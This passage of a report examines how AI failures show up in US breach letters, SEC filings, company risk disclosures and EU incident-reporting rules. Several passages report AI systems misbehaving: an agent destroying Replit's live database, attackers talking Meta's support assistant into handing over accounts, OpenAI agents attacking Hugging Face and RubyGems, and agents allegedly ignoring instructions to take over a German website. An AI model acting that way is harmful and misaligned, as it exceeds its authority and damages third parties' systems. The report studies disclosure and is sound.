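Where a state publishes letters, a researcher can look beyond the category. For breaches reported in 2025, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse gathered 8,019 filings published by state attorneys general and the US Department of Health and Human Services. It grouped them into 4,080 breach events, since one breach often produces filings in several states. It had letters for 1,647 of these events, and only 17% of those 1,647 had a letter that mentioned a specific attack method, such as ransomware, phishing, malware or a software flaw.

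Most letters used stock phrases. About 80% mentioned "suspicious activity", 68% referred to a "security incident", and 45% described "unauthorized access" without explaining how the attacker got in. Ransomware appeared in 111 letters and phishing in 105. The organisation believes the ransomware figure is almost certainly too low, because many letters mention only "encryption" or "network disruption". The published results have no category for AI.

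These phrases could describe several of the six cases equally well. The employer in case C could truthfully write that it had noticed suspicious activity and found unauthorised access to payroll records. Most readers would assume a hacker was responsible, although it was the employer's own software that had accessed the records.

The 17% figure is an incomplete measure of candour because it counts only letters that mention an attack method, and some breaches have no attacker. A shop that wrote that its chatbot had shown one customer's record to another would have fully explained the cause, but its letter would not be counted. This hardly affects the overall figure, because accidental disclosures made up only 3% of the year's events. It matters a good deal for AI failures such as B and C, where a search for attack methods could miss the most informative letters.

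Public information about cause has also become scarcer. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) covers 1,969 breach events first reported between January and June. The organisation could not determine even a broad cause from public filings for 33.8% of them, up from 22.6% in 2022. One reason is that states increasingly publish only a summary table, and the proportion of events with a public letter fell from 70% to 62% over the same period. But the proportion of unclassifiable events more than doubled even among those with a full letter, so changes in what states publish can't explain all of the increase.

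Privacy Rights Clearinghouse rebuilt its database early in 2026 and added six state sources, so the 33.8% is not comparable with the 50% in its report for 2025 and does not show an improvement. The comparison with 2022 is safer because both figures come from the rebuilt database.

The Identity Theft Resource Center, a nonprofit that helps victims of identity crime, separately tracked 1,803 data compromises in the first half of 2026. Only 24% of that period's notices gave details of the attack vector (how the attacker got in), the lowest share the center has recorded, according to its *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace for Record* (2026). Almost all notices gave a root cause in 2020, but only 30% did in 2025, according to NetSec.News' *ITRC Reports Record Number of U.S. Data Breaches in 2025*.

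The centre's announcement does not define what counts as a detail, so a letter that mentioned "ransomware" without explaining how the criminals got in might or might not qualify. "Root cause" and "attack vector" also differ slightly in meaning, so the fall from nearly 100% to 24% may partly reflect a change in what the centre measured. The decline is easier to believe than its size, because Privacy Rights Clearinghouse also found a decline, using a method it describes in more detail.

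In its announcement, the centre reported 14 zero-day attacks in six months, compared with 17 in all of 2025. These attacks exploit software flaws unknown to the software's maker. The centre attributes the rise partly to AI tools that find flaws faster than people can. That may well be right, but the announcement does not link any of the 14 attacks to an AI tool. At most, they would be cases of AI involvement like case E.

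Counts in small categories are especially sensitive to how the filings are coded. The centre counted three cases of insider wrongdoing in 2025 and 21 in the first half of 2026, which it called a sevenfold increase. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse recorded 21 insider events in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026, a much smaller increase. The two counts nearly agree for 2026 but differ by a factor of seven for 2025. The two organisations may define an insider differently or draw on different filings. A count of AI failures from the same records would probably also be small, and two careful researchers could easily disagree about whether it was rising.

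The Connecticut attorney general's office found that businesses often fail to explain in their breach letters why they hold the person's data, what information was exposed, and how they are connected with the breach, according to LexBlog's summary of the office's enforcement report. The office received more than 1,830 breach notifications in 2025, as well as more than 60 consumer complaints related to breaches. The number of notifications was about nine times Washington's annual figure, though Washington's 500-resident threshold probably explains much of the difference.

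The last of these omissions matters most when the breach happened at a vendor. In April 2026 attackers broke into Canvas, a learning platform owned by Instructure, which says more than 8,000 institutions use it. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that only 13 of those institutions filed their own notifications, and that the incident produced 15 public filings in four states. In case D, each of the vendor's clients writes to its own customers. If a client's letter mentions only "a third-party provider", its customers cannot tell that the provider sold an AI assistant, and a researcher cannot connect that letter with other clients' letters about the same theft.

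## Securities filings and the test of materiality

Organisations write state breach letters for the people whose data got out. A listed company may also have to tell its investors under a federal rule. The rule defines an incident more broadly than California or Washington defines a breach, and its definition covers nearly every AI failure that affects a company's own systems or data. But companies have to report only material incidents, and few AI failures seem to be material.

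### What counts as an incident

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K applies to a "cybersecurity incident", which the SEC defines as "an unauthorized occurrence, or a series of related unauthorized occurrences", on or through a company's information systems that "jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of those systems or the information in them. The wording appears in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter in which five financial trade associations asked the SEC to drop the rule.

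This definition of a cybersecurity incident does not require anyone to acquire information, and it covers information of any kind. An "occurrence" need not be caused by a person, so it doesn't matter whether software can be an "unauthorized person". Because the definition includes "integrity" and "availability", it covers damage as well as disclosure. A listed company that lost a live database to an AI agent, as in the Replit case, would have had a cybersecurity incident, though state breach laws generally would not apply.

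The phrase about a "series" of occurrences in the SEC's definition of an incident also helps with chatbots that leak one record at a time. A company could count the 600 wrong replies as one breach or as 600 under state law, but they are plausibly one incident under the SEC's definition. The trade associations want the phrase removed because they find it unclear. It could refer to repeated attacks by one group, similar attacks by different groups, or incidents over a long period that only have something in common. Their complaint is reasonable, but without the phrase a company could judge each wrong reply separately and find none of them material.

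The table applies the definition to the six test cases, assuming the affected organisation is a listed company. The answers are readings of the text, not rulings by the SEC or a court.

| Case | AI failure? | Cybersecurity incident? | What could make it material |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clerk pastes records into a chatbot | No | Probably | The number and sensitivity of the records |
| B: chatbot reveals another customer's order | Yes | Probably | Very little, unless the fault exposed many customers |
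| C: agent opens payroll records and emails some out | Yes | Yes, if the agent's access was unauthorised | The number of staff affected, relative to the company's size |
| D: thief uses a vendor's stolen keys | No | Yes | How much the thief copied |
| E: criminal attacks a hospital with AI-written code | No | Yes | Disruption to care, as well as stolen data |
| F: another organisation's agent breaks in | Yes | Yes for the victim; probably not for the agent's operator | What the agent reached or damaged |

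Case C is simpler under the SEC's rules than under state law. All 5,000 records count under the SEC's rules, because the agent put their confidentiality at risk when it opened them, whereas state law separates the 30 records it emailed from the 4,970 it only opened. The employer could still dispute whether the access was unauthorised.

In case F the break-in passes through the operator's systems but jeopardises someone else's data. Read literally, the definition covers only harm to the reporting company's own systems and information. A listed operator would therefore probably not have to report the episode under Item 1.05, though it might have to tell investors about it for other reasons, such as a lawsuit. As under state law, the duty to report would fall on the victim.

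### How materiality selects incidents

Materiality depends on what a reasonable investor would consider important. When the consequences of an incident are uncertain, the test weighs how probable they are against how large they would be, as Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) explain in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*. The cause of an incident matters to the test only where it affects what may happen next.

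Materiality depends heavily on a company's size. In Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026), Michelle Reed, a lawyer at Paul Hastings, said that whether a ransomware attack is material can depend on the company's size, its balance sheet and its ability to withstand the attack. Similarly, a chatbot error that exposed the data of 50,000 customers could be material for a small bank but trivial for Alphabet. Since the largest technology companies also run some of the most widely used AI systems, the test keeps many of the failures that researchers would most like to see out of securities filings.

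The four-day deadline starts when the company judges an incident to be material. A machine-generated table from a vendor of SEC data, *List all cybersecurity incidents in a date range*, shows that the time before this judgment can vary by weeks. The heart-monitor maker iRhythm identified an intrusion on 8 June 2026 and judged it material on 10 June. Navient, a student loan company, learned of an attack on one of its law firms on 8 June and judged it material on 29 June. Stryker, which makes medical devices, took from 11 March to 9 April to reach its judgment.

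Item 1.05 requires a company to describe an incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, but does not separately require it to state the cause, name the software or give the number of people affected. A company may also leave out technical details that would hamper its response. SIFMA and the other associations say they warned the SEC in 2022 that detailed accounts of repairs could help attackers, and the SEC dropped some of the most detailed requirements before it adopted the rule in 2023.

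A company that does not yet have some of the required information can say so and amend the filing later. River Financial, an Alabama bank company hit by ransomware, filed four updates in about five weeks. It made its first filing under Item 1.05 before deciding whether the incident was material, so even the mandatory item includes some reports that companies filed out of caution.

### Voluntary reports under Item 8.01

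Companies can also report an incident voluntarily under Item 8.01 of the same form, which covers "other events" that a company thinks may interest investors. The vendor's table lists 31 companies that disclosed an incident on Form 8-K between 1 March and 18 August 2026. Sixteen used Item 8.01 and two used Item 7.01, which is also for voluntary disclosures. Thirteen used Item 1.05, including Stryker, which first filed under Item 8.01 and moved to Item 1.05 when it determined that the incident was material.

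These numbers are far smaller than the 1,969 breach events that Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counted for the first half of 2026. An investor who looked only at Item 1.05 would also miss more than half of the companies in the vendor's table.

Voluntary reports can be as specific as mandatory ones. RCI Hospitality, a nightclub company, voluntarily reported under Item 8.01 that an intruder had exploited an "insecure direct object reference", a flaw that lets someone open other people's records by changing an identifier in a web request. The software company 8x8, reporting under Item 1.05, named the outside product a thief used to reach its customer database. Both companies gave more detail about the cause than the form requires.

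Of the 31 entries, only the one for CB Financial Services mentions AI, but AI may have played a part in others. Five of the other 30 attribute the intrusion to social engineering, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving access, possibly with AI-generated voices or messages. The vendor's one-paragraph summaries may also omit details that are in the filings.

### CB Financial's report of unauthorised AI use

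CB Financial Services owns Community Bank, a regional bank in Pennsylvania. The company's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on 11 May, disclosed "an internal incident involving the handling of certain non-public customer information" with an AI application that the bank had not authorised. The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls this the first Item 1.05 filing to result from unauthorised use of an AI tool.

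The bank learned of the incident on Tuesday 5 May. On Thursday 7 May the company judged it material, citing the "volume and sensitive nature" of the information, which included customers' names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth. It filed the following Monday, two business days before the deadline. The incident did not affect the bank's operations, payment systems or core technology, and the company did not expect a material effect on its finances.

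A company can call an incident material and still forecast no material financial effect, because investors may reasonably care about lawsuits, regulators' reactions and weak internal controls before anyone can estimate their financial effect. According to Wilson Sonsini, several plaintiffs' law firms had already announced investigations. CB Financial is also a small company, with a market value of about $174 million, so a large leak of Social Security numbers matters more to it than to a national bank.

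Another small bank company, SR Bancorp, treated a similar loss of data differently. In July 2026 it reported under Item 8.01 that an intruder had taken customers' names, Social Security numbers, account numbers and dates of birth from an accounting firm that worked for its bank. Fewer customers may have been affected, or the company may have thought a break-in at a supplier reflected less badly on its own controls. The reason isn't clear from the public summary of the filing, but two careful companies can reach different conclusions about similar data.

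CB Financial's filing leaves out most of what someone studying AI failures would want:

- the name and type of the application
- the number of customers affected
- how their information reached the application, and who received it
- the root cause, which the bank was still investigating

The filing does not mention an employee either. Wilson Sonsini writes that the incident arose "presumably" from a bank employee's attempt to work more efficiently. This is the most likely reading, and it would make the incident a real example of case A. The company's wording would also fit other events. For example, an employee might have connected an unapproved AI agent to the bank's files, and the agent might have sent out records the employee never meant to share, which would be an AI failure resembling case C. The filing is good evidence of AI involvement and of shadow AI, but it doesn't show whether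 an AI system failed.

Some of these gaps are easy to excuse. Six days after discovering the incident, the bank may not have known how it happened. It could explain the cause in an amendment, but the vendor's table records none by CB Financial up to 18 August, though it records amendments by four other companies. An amendment has to supply information that Item 1.05 requires and that was missing from the first filing, and it is debatable whether the "nature" of an incident includes its root cause. Even if the bank learned exactly what went wrong, it could reasonably conclude that the form did not require it to disclose the cause.

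The company also wrote that it was notifying customers as federal and state law required. Letters to customers might reveal more, but they seldom explain causes, and many states exempt banks that follow the federal rules.

### Whether the rule will last

CB Financial made its filing because of Item 1.05, and the item's future is uncertain. As of January 2026, the SEC had not rolled back the 2023 rule, according to Bloomberg Government. But that month the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, began a wide review of Regulation S-K, the rules on what listed companies must disclose. In a statement reproduced as *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he invited the public to suggest amendments. The trade associations' letter of 10 April was one of the replies.

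The associations want the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 and Regulation S-K's Item 106, which requires companies to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risk. If the SEC keeps the two items, the associations want it to narrow both and protect companies from liability for forward-looking statements about cybersecurity, according to freewritings.law. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* reports that the SEC could well rescind the incident rule, since a commissioner who dissented from it in 2023 is now in the majority.

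The SEC is broadly moving toward deregulation. Its latest agenda contains 38 potential rulemakings and emphasises lighter burdens on companies, according to LexBlog's *Updated SEC Rulemaking Agenda Published* (2026). But the revision of Regulation S-K that it proposed on 13 November 2026 concerns executive pay, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). Companies were still filing under Item 1.05 at the end of July.

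The associations argue that investors would lose little if the item disappeared. Companies would still have to include material cyber risks in their periodic reports, could still announce incidents under Item 8.01, and would still be liable for misleading statements. SIFMA and its co-signatories also ask why cybersecurity should be treated differently from AI, since Atkins declined in December 2025 to require specific disclosures about AI on the ground that the general rules already cover whatever is material.

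This is a fair argument about incidents that hurt a company's finances, which investors would learn about sooner or later. It works less well for CB Financial, which expected no material financial effect. Its accounts might never have reflected the incident, and under Item 8.01 it could have chosen not to file. Leaks of personal data through an unapproved AI tool may often harm customers seriously while costing the company little. If the SEC rescinds Item 1.05, such reports will probably become rarer on Form 8-K, and state notices will matter more.

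### AI incidents and the risks companies disclose

Listed companies disclose AI risks far more often in their annual and quarterly reports than on Form 8-K. These disclosures appear in risk factors, the passages that warn investors of what might go wrong. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% by 2025.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared these warnings with actual AI incidents. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 securities filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. For 1,901 incidents, they had suitable filings from before and after the event. They sorted the incidents and the risk factors into the same 24 types of risk, such as privacy violations or false information,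 and checked whether each company had disclosed the type of risk involved in its incident.

| | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed by the next periodic filing** | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| **Not disclosed by then** | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Half of the incidents therefore involved a type of risk that the company did not disclose before or after the incident. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk type for 67% of system failures (AI systems that make errors, perform badly or come under attack), but for only 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation and damage to the news media. In November 2024, for example, a change to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings contained no matching risk.

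Companies never disclosed the risk type for 30–42% of incidents in the group that includes security vulnerabilities in AI systems, and for 55–64% in the group that includes privacy violations. Data leaks fall somewhere between these two groups.

Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in who can make the company pay. A customer whose data leaks can complain, sue or leave, all of which are financial risks. Disinformation harms the public at large, so it rarely gives any one person a claim. They conclude that securities filings record risks to companies rather than harms to people. The explanation is plausible, and it fits CB Financial's decision to report a leak of Social Security numbers. But the study covers only what companies disclosed and doesn't measure what incidents cost them. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate incidents that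 cost a company nothing from those whose costs the company kept out of its filings.

#### A test of warnings, not of incident reports

In the 67% figure, a system failure counted as disclosed if the company's risk factors mentioned that type of risk, however generally, so the figure doesn't mean that companies told investors about two-thirds of their AI failures. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat invented answers in long conversations, the match was the sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" in a Microsoft filing.

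The researchers checked 94 of the incidents that companies had covered in their filings both before and after the event. In 89 cases, the matching passage described the kind of harm that occurred, but one coder judged that 43 of those passages described it only in general terms. Most of the specific passages came from Tesla and concerned crashes involving its driver-assistance system. The study's estimate of coverage is therefore generous. Under a stricter test, more than half of the incidents would not count as covered.

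Reports of actual incidents, which could show how AI systems fail, were much rarer. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%, and another 23 led to risk-factor changes that referred specifically to the incident's technology, product or harm.

The timing of the warnings also suggests that they have little to do with a company's own experience. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 cases of a company starting to disclose a type of AI risk. Only 6% followed an incident of the same type at that company in the previous year, but 94% fell in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and 27% fell in the first quarter of 2024 alone. Companies seem to have added AI warnings because AI had become an obvious thing to warn about. Earlier cybersecurity research, which the study cites, found a similar pattern. Risk factors were associated with later breaches until the SEC issued guidance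 in 2011, after which companies disclosed cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed.

A company that adds one general sentence about inaccurate output covers every later incident of that type without telling investors anything about any of them. This makes the fall in the share of incidents with no matching disclosure, from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, less impressive. Eric Juergens of the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton told Bloomberg Government that a risk factor that applied to 95% of companies would be easy to draft but would not tell an investor much.

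The study has other limits. The databases depend on press coverage, so they favour large companies that English-language media follow. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. The sample also leaves out private developers such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Language models did most of the classification. Their labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, but they may have misclassified some of the rest.

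The contrast between 67% and 2% also depends partly on how finely one divides the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the share of social system harms that companies never disclosed falls from 98% to 58%, while the share of system failures stays at 33%. The researchers prefer the finer types because, under the broad categories, a warning about inaccurate chatbot output counts as a warning about damage to the news media.

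#### Which incidents reach the filings

Chincholikar and Chawla asked whether investors could find a particular incident in a company's filings. They took 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026 and involving 21 American listed companies, and searched the companies' current, quarterly and annual reports for the 12 months after each incident.

The filings identified four incidents (1.3%). For three more, they disclosed a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly describing the incident behind it. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general language about the same technology or the same kind of harm, and that language matched both in just 84 cases. The researchers found nothing relevant for the remaining 22.

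The keyword searches could have missed some disclosures, so Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents where they had found no specific disclosure. They found no missed disclosures. The category for lawsuits and investigations is less reliable, because a second coder classified all three cases differently. There were so few positive results that a handful of changes would noticeably alter the percentages, but such disclosures would still be rare.

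The two studies agree closely, with 1.3% of incidents identified in one and 1.7% reported by companies in the other. They don't independently confirm each other, because both draw on the AI Incident Database and both samples come largely from incidents at a few technology companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of Chincholikar and Chawla's 307 incidents. Few single incidents would be material at companies of that size, so a sample of small banks might give a different rate.

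The seven incidents that reached the filings mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment for Cruise, its self-driving car business. Mistaken chatbot replies rarely produce an entry in the accounts, and none of the 57 incidents that involved errors by generative AI led to a specific disclosure.

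Chincholikar and Chawla stress that a missing disclosure is not evidence of wrongdoing. An incident may have been immaterial, or the company may have announced it elsewhere, such as on its website or in a call with analysts. Companies in the United States also had no general duty to report AI incidents during the study period, although some researchers have proposed adding one to Form 8-K.

### Warnings about risks that have already occurred

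Risk factors usually describe what "may" or "could" happen. This wording is natural before an incident, but it can mislead afterwards. Someone who reads that hackers "could" manipulate a company's chatbot will probably assume that no one has done it yet.

In its January 2026 annual report, Meta warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". In April hackers began persuading Meta's AI support assistant to link Instagram accounts to email addresses they controlled, so they could reset the passwords and take over the accounts. The victims included the retailer Sephora and an account that had belonged to the Obama White House. This was an AI failure under the definition used here, because Meta did not intend the assistant to give strangers control of accounts. Meta revised the relevant passage in its next periodic filing, but Allmendinger and colleagues found that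 the new text added nothing about this type of risk.

They do not accuse Meta of breaking the law, and the law here is unsettled. The SEC has settled cases against companies that presented a risk as hypothetical after it had occurred. Altaba, formerly Yahoo, paid $35 million in 2018 over a large data breach, and Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 over the misuse of user data. Pearson, an education company, settled in 2021. Investors can also sue over such statements, and in 2023 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let such claims against Facebook proceed. Other appeals courts apply a narrower standard. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the Facebook case but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

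In 2024 the Supreme Court held that private investors cannot sue for a pure omission under the main rule against securities fraud, even if the SEC's rules required the missing information. The SEC can still act, but a company that has never mentioned a type of AI risk may be safer from investors' lawsuits than one that warned about it and did not update the warning.

Companies can avoid presenting a past failure as hypothetical without revealing much about it. Tesla stated in its annual report for 2020 that people had already died or been injured in accidents involving its vehicles, and that it expected more such accidents. The statement is accurate, but it identifies no crash. A company could write in the same way that its AI systems have disclosed personal data and may do so again. Investors would learn that at least one incident had occurred, but not when it happened or what the system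 did.

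## Incident reporting in the European Union

Several European reporting rules require an organisation to explain why an incident happened, which the SEC's form and Washington's breach law do not. These explanations go to authorities, which seldom publish them. The legal definitions also have gaps, but lack of access to the explanations is the bigger problem for people outside government who study AI failures.

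### Four overlapping duties

A single incident may have to be reported under more than one European law. If a bank's AI agent sends customers' records to an outsider, the bank may have to report a personal data breach to the data protection authority under the GDPR, and a major incident to its financial supervisor under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). DORA covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, places a similar duty on organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. The AI Act's reporting duty falls mainly on the company that provides the AI system.

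| Law | What organisations must report | Deadlines | What the report asks about cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A personal data breach: a security breach that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it | 72 hours | The "nature" of the breach |
| NIS2 | A significant incident: one that causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that | In the final report, the type of threat or the root cause |
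| DORA | A major incident: one with a high adverse impact on systems that support critical or important functions | First notice 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it; an update 72 hours later; final report a month after the update | In the final report, the root cause, from a fixed list and in free text |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident: one in which an AI system leads to a listed grave harm | 15, 10 or 2 days, depending on the harm | In the draft form, what went wrong, the likely causality and the root causes |

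The GDPR has the broadest definition of a personal data breach. It covers accidents, and it covers access as well as disclosure, so an employer would not have to work out whether anyone had "acquired" the payroll files that its AI agent opened. It also includes any information about an identifiable person, such as the names, addresses and order histories that California and Washington leave off their lists of covered data. An organisation can skip the report only if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

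The GDPR requires little information about the cause of a breach. Under Article 33, a notification must describe the nature of the breach, the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the organisation's response. An organisation can supply all of this without explaining why the breach happened, though an authority may ask for more on its own form or in a follow-up. The organisation must also keep a record of every breach, reported or not, for the authority to inspect. The European data protection authorities advise in joint guidelines that this record should include the causes. Company files may therefore contain unpublished explanations of many small AI leaks.

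Under Article 23 of NIS2, the final report must give the "type of threat or root cause" that probably triggered the incident. This wording arguably allows a hospital to report ransomware without explaining how the criminals got in. The early warning covers whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act, a question that fits poorly when an AI agent has done the damage without anyone intending it.

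DORA is stricter, as its reporting template, set out in Regulation 2025/302, requires the firm to classify the cause as malicious actions, process failure, system failure or malfunction, human error or external events. The firm then picks a more detailed category and explains the cause in its own words. Neither this template nor Article 23 of NIS2 mentions AI. In case C, a bank could justify choosing "system malfunction", "process failure" or "human error", depending on whether it blamed the agent, the access controls or the person who set them. A count of reports by category would not show the agent's involvement, though a supervisor might learn of it from the bank's written explanation.

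Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities in products with digital elements, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The maker of an AI assistant might have to report a flaw that attackers were using to plant instructions, even before anyone had lost data.

The Commission's plan for a longer GDPR deadline and a higher reporting threshold is still a proposal, part of a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Legislators split off the AI provisions and passed them first, and the rest of the package was not yet law when those provisions took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The proposal would also create a single entry point for reports under several laws and a common form for GDPR breaches. The form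 could include a question about cause, but under the higher threshold many small leaks, including most that resemble case B, would no longer reach the authorities.

### Serious incidents under Article 73

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
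- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights"
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list does not mention data leaks, so a leak usually has to qualify as an infringement of fundamental rights. In principle it can, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data and the GDPR puts that protection into effect. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would require a report only where an infringement interferes significantly with Charter rights "on a large scale". A chatbot that reveals one customer's parcel details falls far short of that standard. In one of the draft's examples, which concerns privacy, a risk-scoring tool infers genetic predispositions from people's pharmacy purchases, and those with certain hereditary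 conditions then pay higher premiums.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If someone has died, the deadline is 10 days, and the provider must report even if it only suspects a link. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a violation of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. A provider that does not yet know enough can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

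The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft, with a reporting form, on 26 September and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version, so the details may change.

The draft defines a malfunction as a system "not performing as intended", or falling short of the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. This is very close to this report's definition of an AI failure, and no other official definition among the European duties comes near it. The draft's examples include misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. To decide whether a malfunction caused a harm, the provider asks whether the harm would have happened without it. A system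 can also cause harm indirectly, for example when it misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the reading and gives the wrong treatment.

The draft excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors or by uses the provider could not reasonably have foreseen. This sensibly limits the provider's responsibility, but it also gives a provider some reason to describe an ambiguous failure as the user's mistake.

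The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), is much more useful to an investigator than the American forms. It covers the system's name, software version and intended purpose, what went wrong with it, the effects and the "likely causality". A final report must add the provider's evaluation of possible root causes. The intended purpose and the account of what went wrong give a reader most of what they need to tell whether the AI failed or was merely involved. The form also includes a statement that submitting it is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident, which should make it a little easier to be candid.

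Article 73 also protects evidence of what caused an incident. After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft lists modifying log files, overwriting training data and disabling monitoring tools as possible alterations. This rule may matter as much as the reporting form for AI agents, because the logs may be the only record of what an agent read and why it acted.

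Some important failures will not be reported on the AI Act form. If a provider is subject to another EU law with equivalent reporting duties, Article 73 requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft treats NIS2 and DORA as equivalent laws for certain uses. A bank would report under the AI Act if its own credit-scoring system discriminated by postcode. If the same system crashed and corrupted customers' accounts, the bank would report only under DORA, whose template has no category for AI. A software company that sold the system to banks might still have to report the crash under the AI Act, because DORA's reporting duty falls on the financial firm. In the draft, the Commission promises more guidance on how the laws interact.

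### Whether Article 73 applies yet

Article 73 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably binds nobody before 2 December 2027 because of how the Digital Omnibus amended the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes line by line. Article 113 makes the Act apply from 2 August 2026, with some exceptions. One exception postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the requirements for those systems. No exception mentions Article 73, which is in Chapter IX.

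The reporting duty in Article 73 applies only to "providers of high-risk AI systems". No system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, so until then no provider has to report incidents under it.

An authority that fined a provider in 2026 for failing to report under Article 73 would have to rely on a classification that did not yet have legal effect, and a court would be unlikely to accept that. A strict reader could object that anyone can already see from the classification rules which systems they will cover, and that legislators could easily have listed Article 73 if they had wanted to postpone it. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a law firm's guide, sensibly warns companies against assuming a blanket extension and tells them to check the date for each obligation.

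Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement ends in December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Even then, Article 111 exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. A recruitment system that a company starts selling in mid-2027 and never significantly redesigns might therefore never lead to an Article 73 report, even if it harms applicants. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

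Under the Omnibus, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will, with some exceptions, report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Other providers will report to national authorities, which must pass every serious incident on to the Commission at once. The Commission should eventually have a nearly complete collection of European reports.

### Article 55 and the most capable models

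A separate reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which Article 55 calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. Reports under this duty must cover possible corrective measures as well as the incident.

The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, and a model by itself is not a system. The Commission's guidelines and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show compliance, fill that gap. On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a reporting template based on the code's Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. As with the form for high-risk systems, a report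 is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal.

Under Commitment 9, providers should report more causal detail than under any other duty described here, including the chain of events and a root-cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The code also sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that Article 73 lacks. A provider that followed the code fully would give the AI Office almost everything an investigator could want to know about an agent that broke into another organisation.

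#### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI reported its agent's attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September 2026 that the company had filed no formal report on a second episode, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent security researchers said that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. The AI Office knew of the episode and was in contact with the company.

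Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions, took over a German website and used it as an improvised discussion forum. When the story broke in September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported this incident. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, which would reconcile the two accounts, but there is no public register where readers could check.

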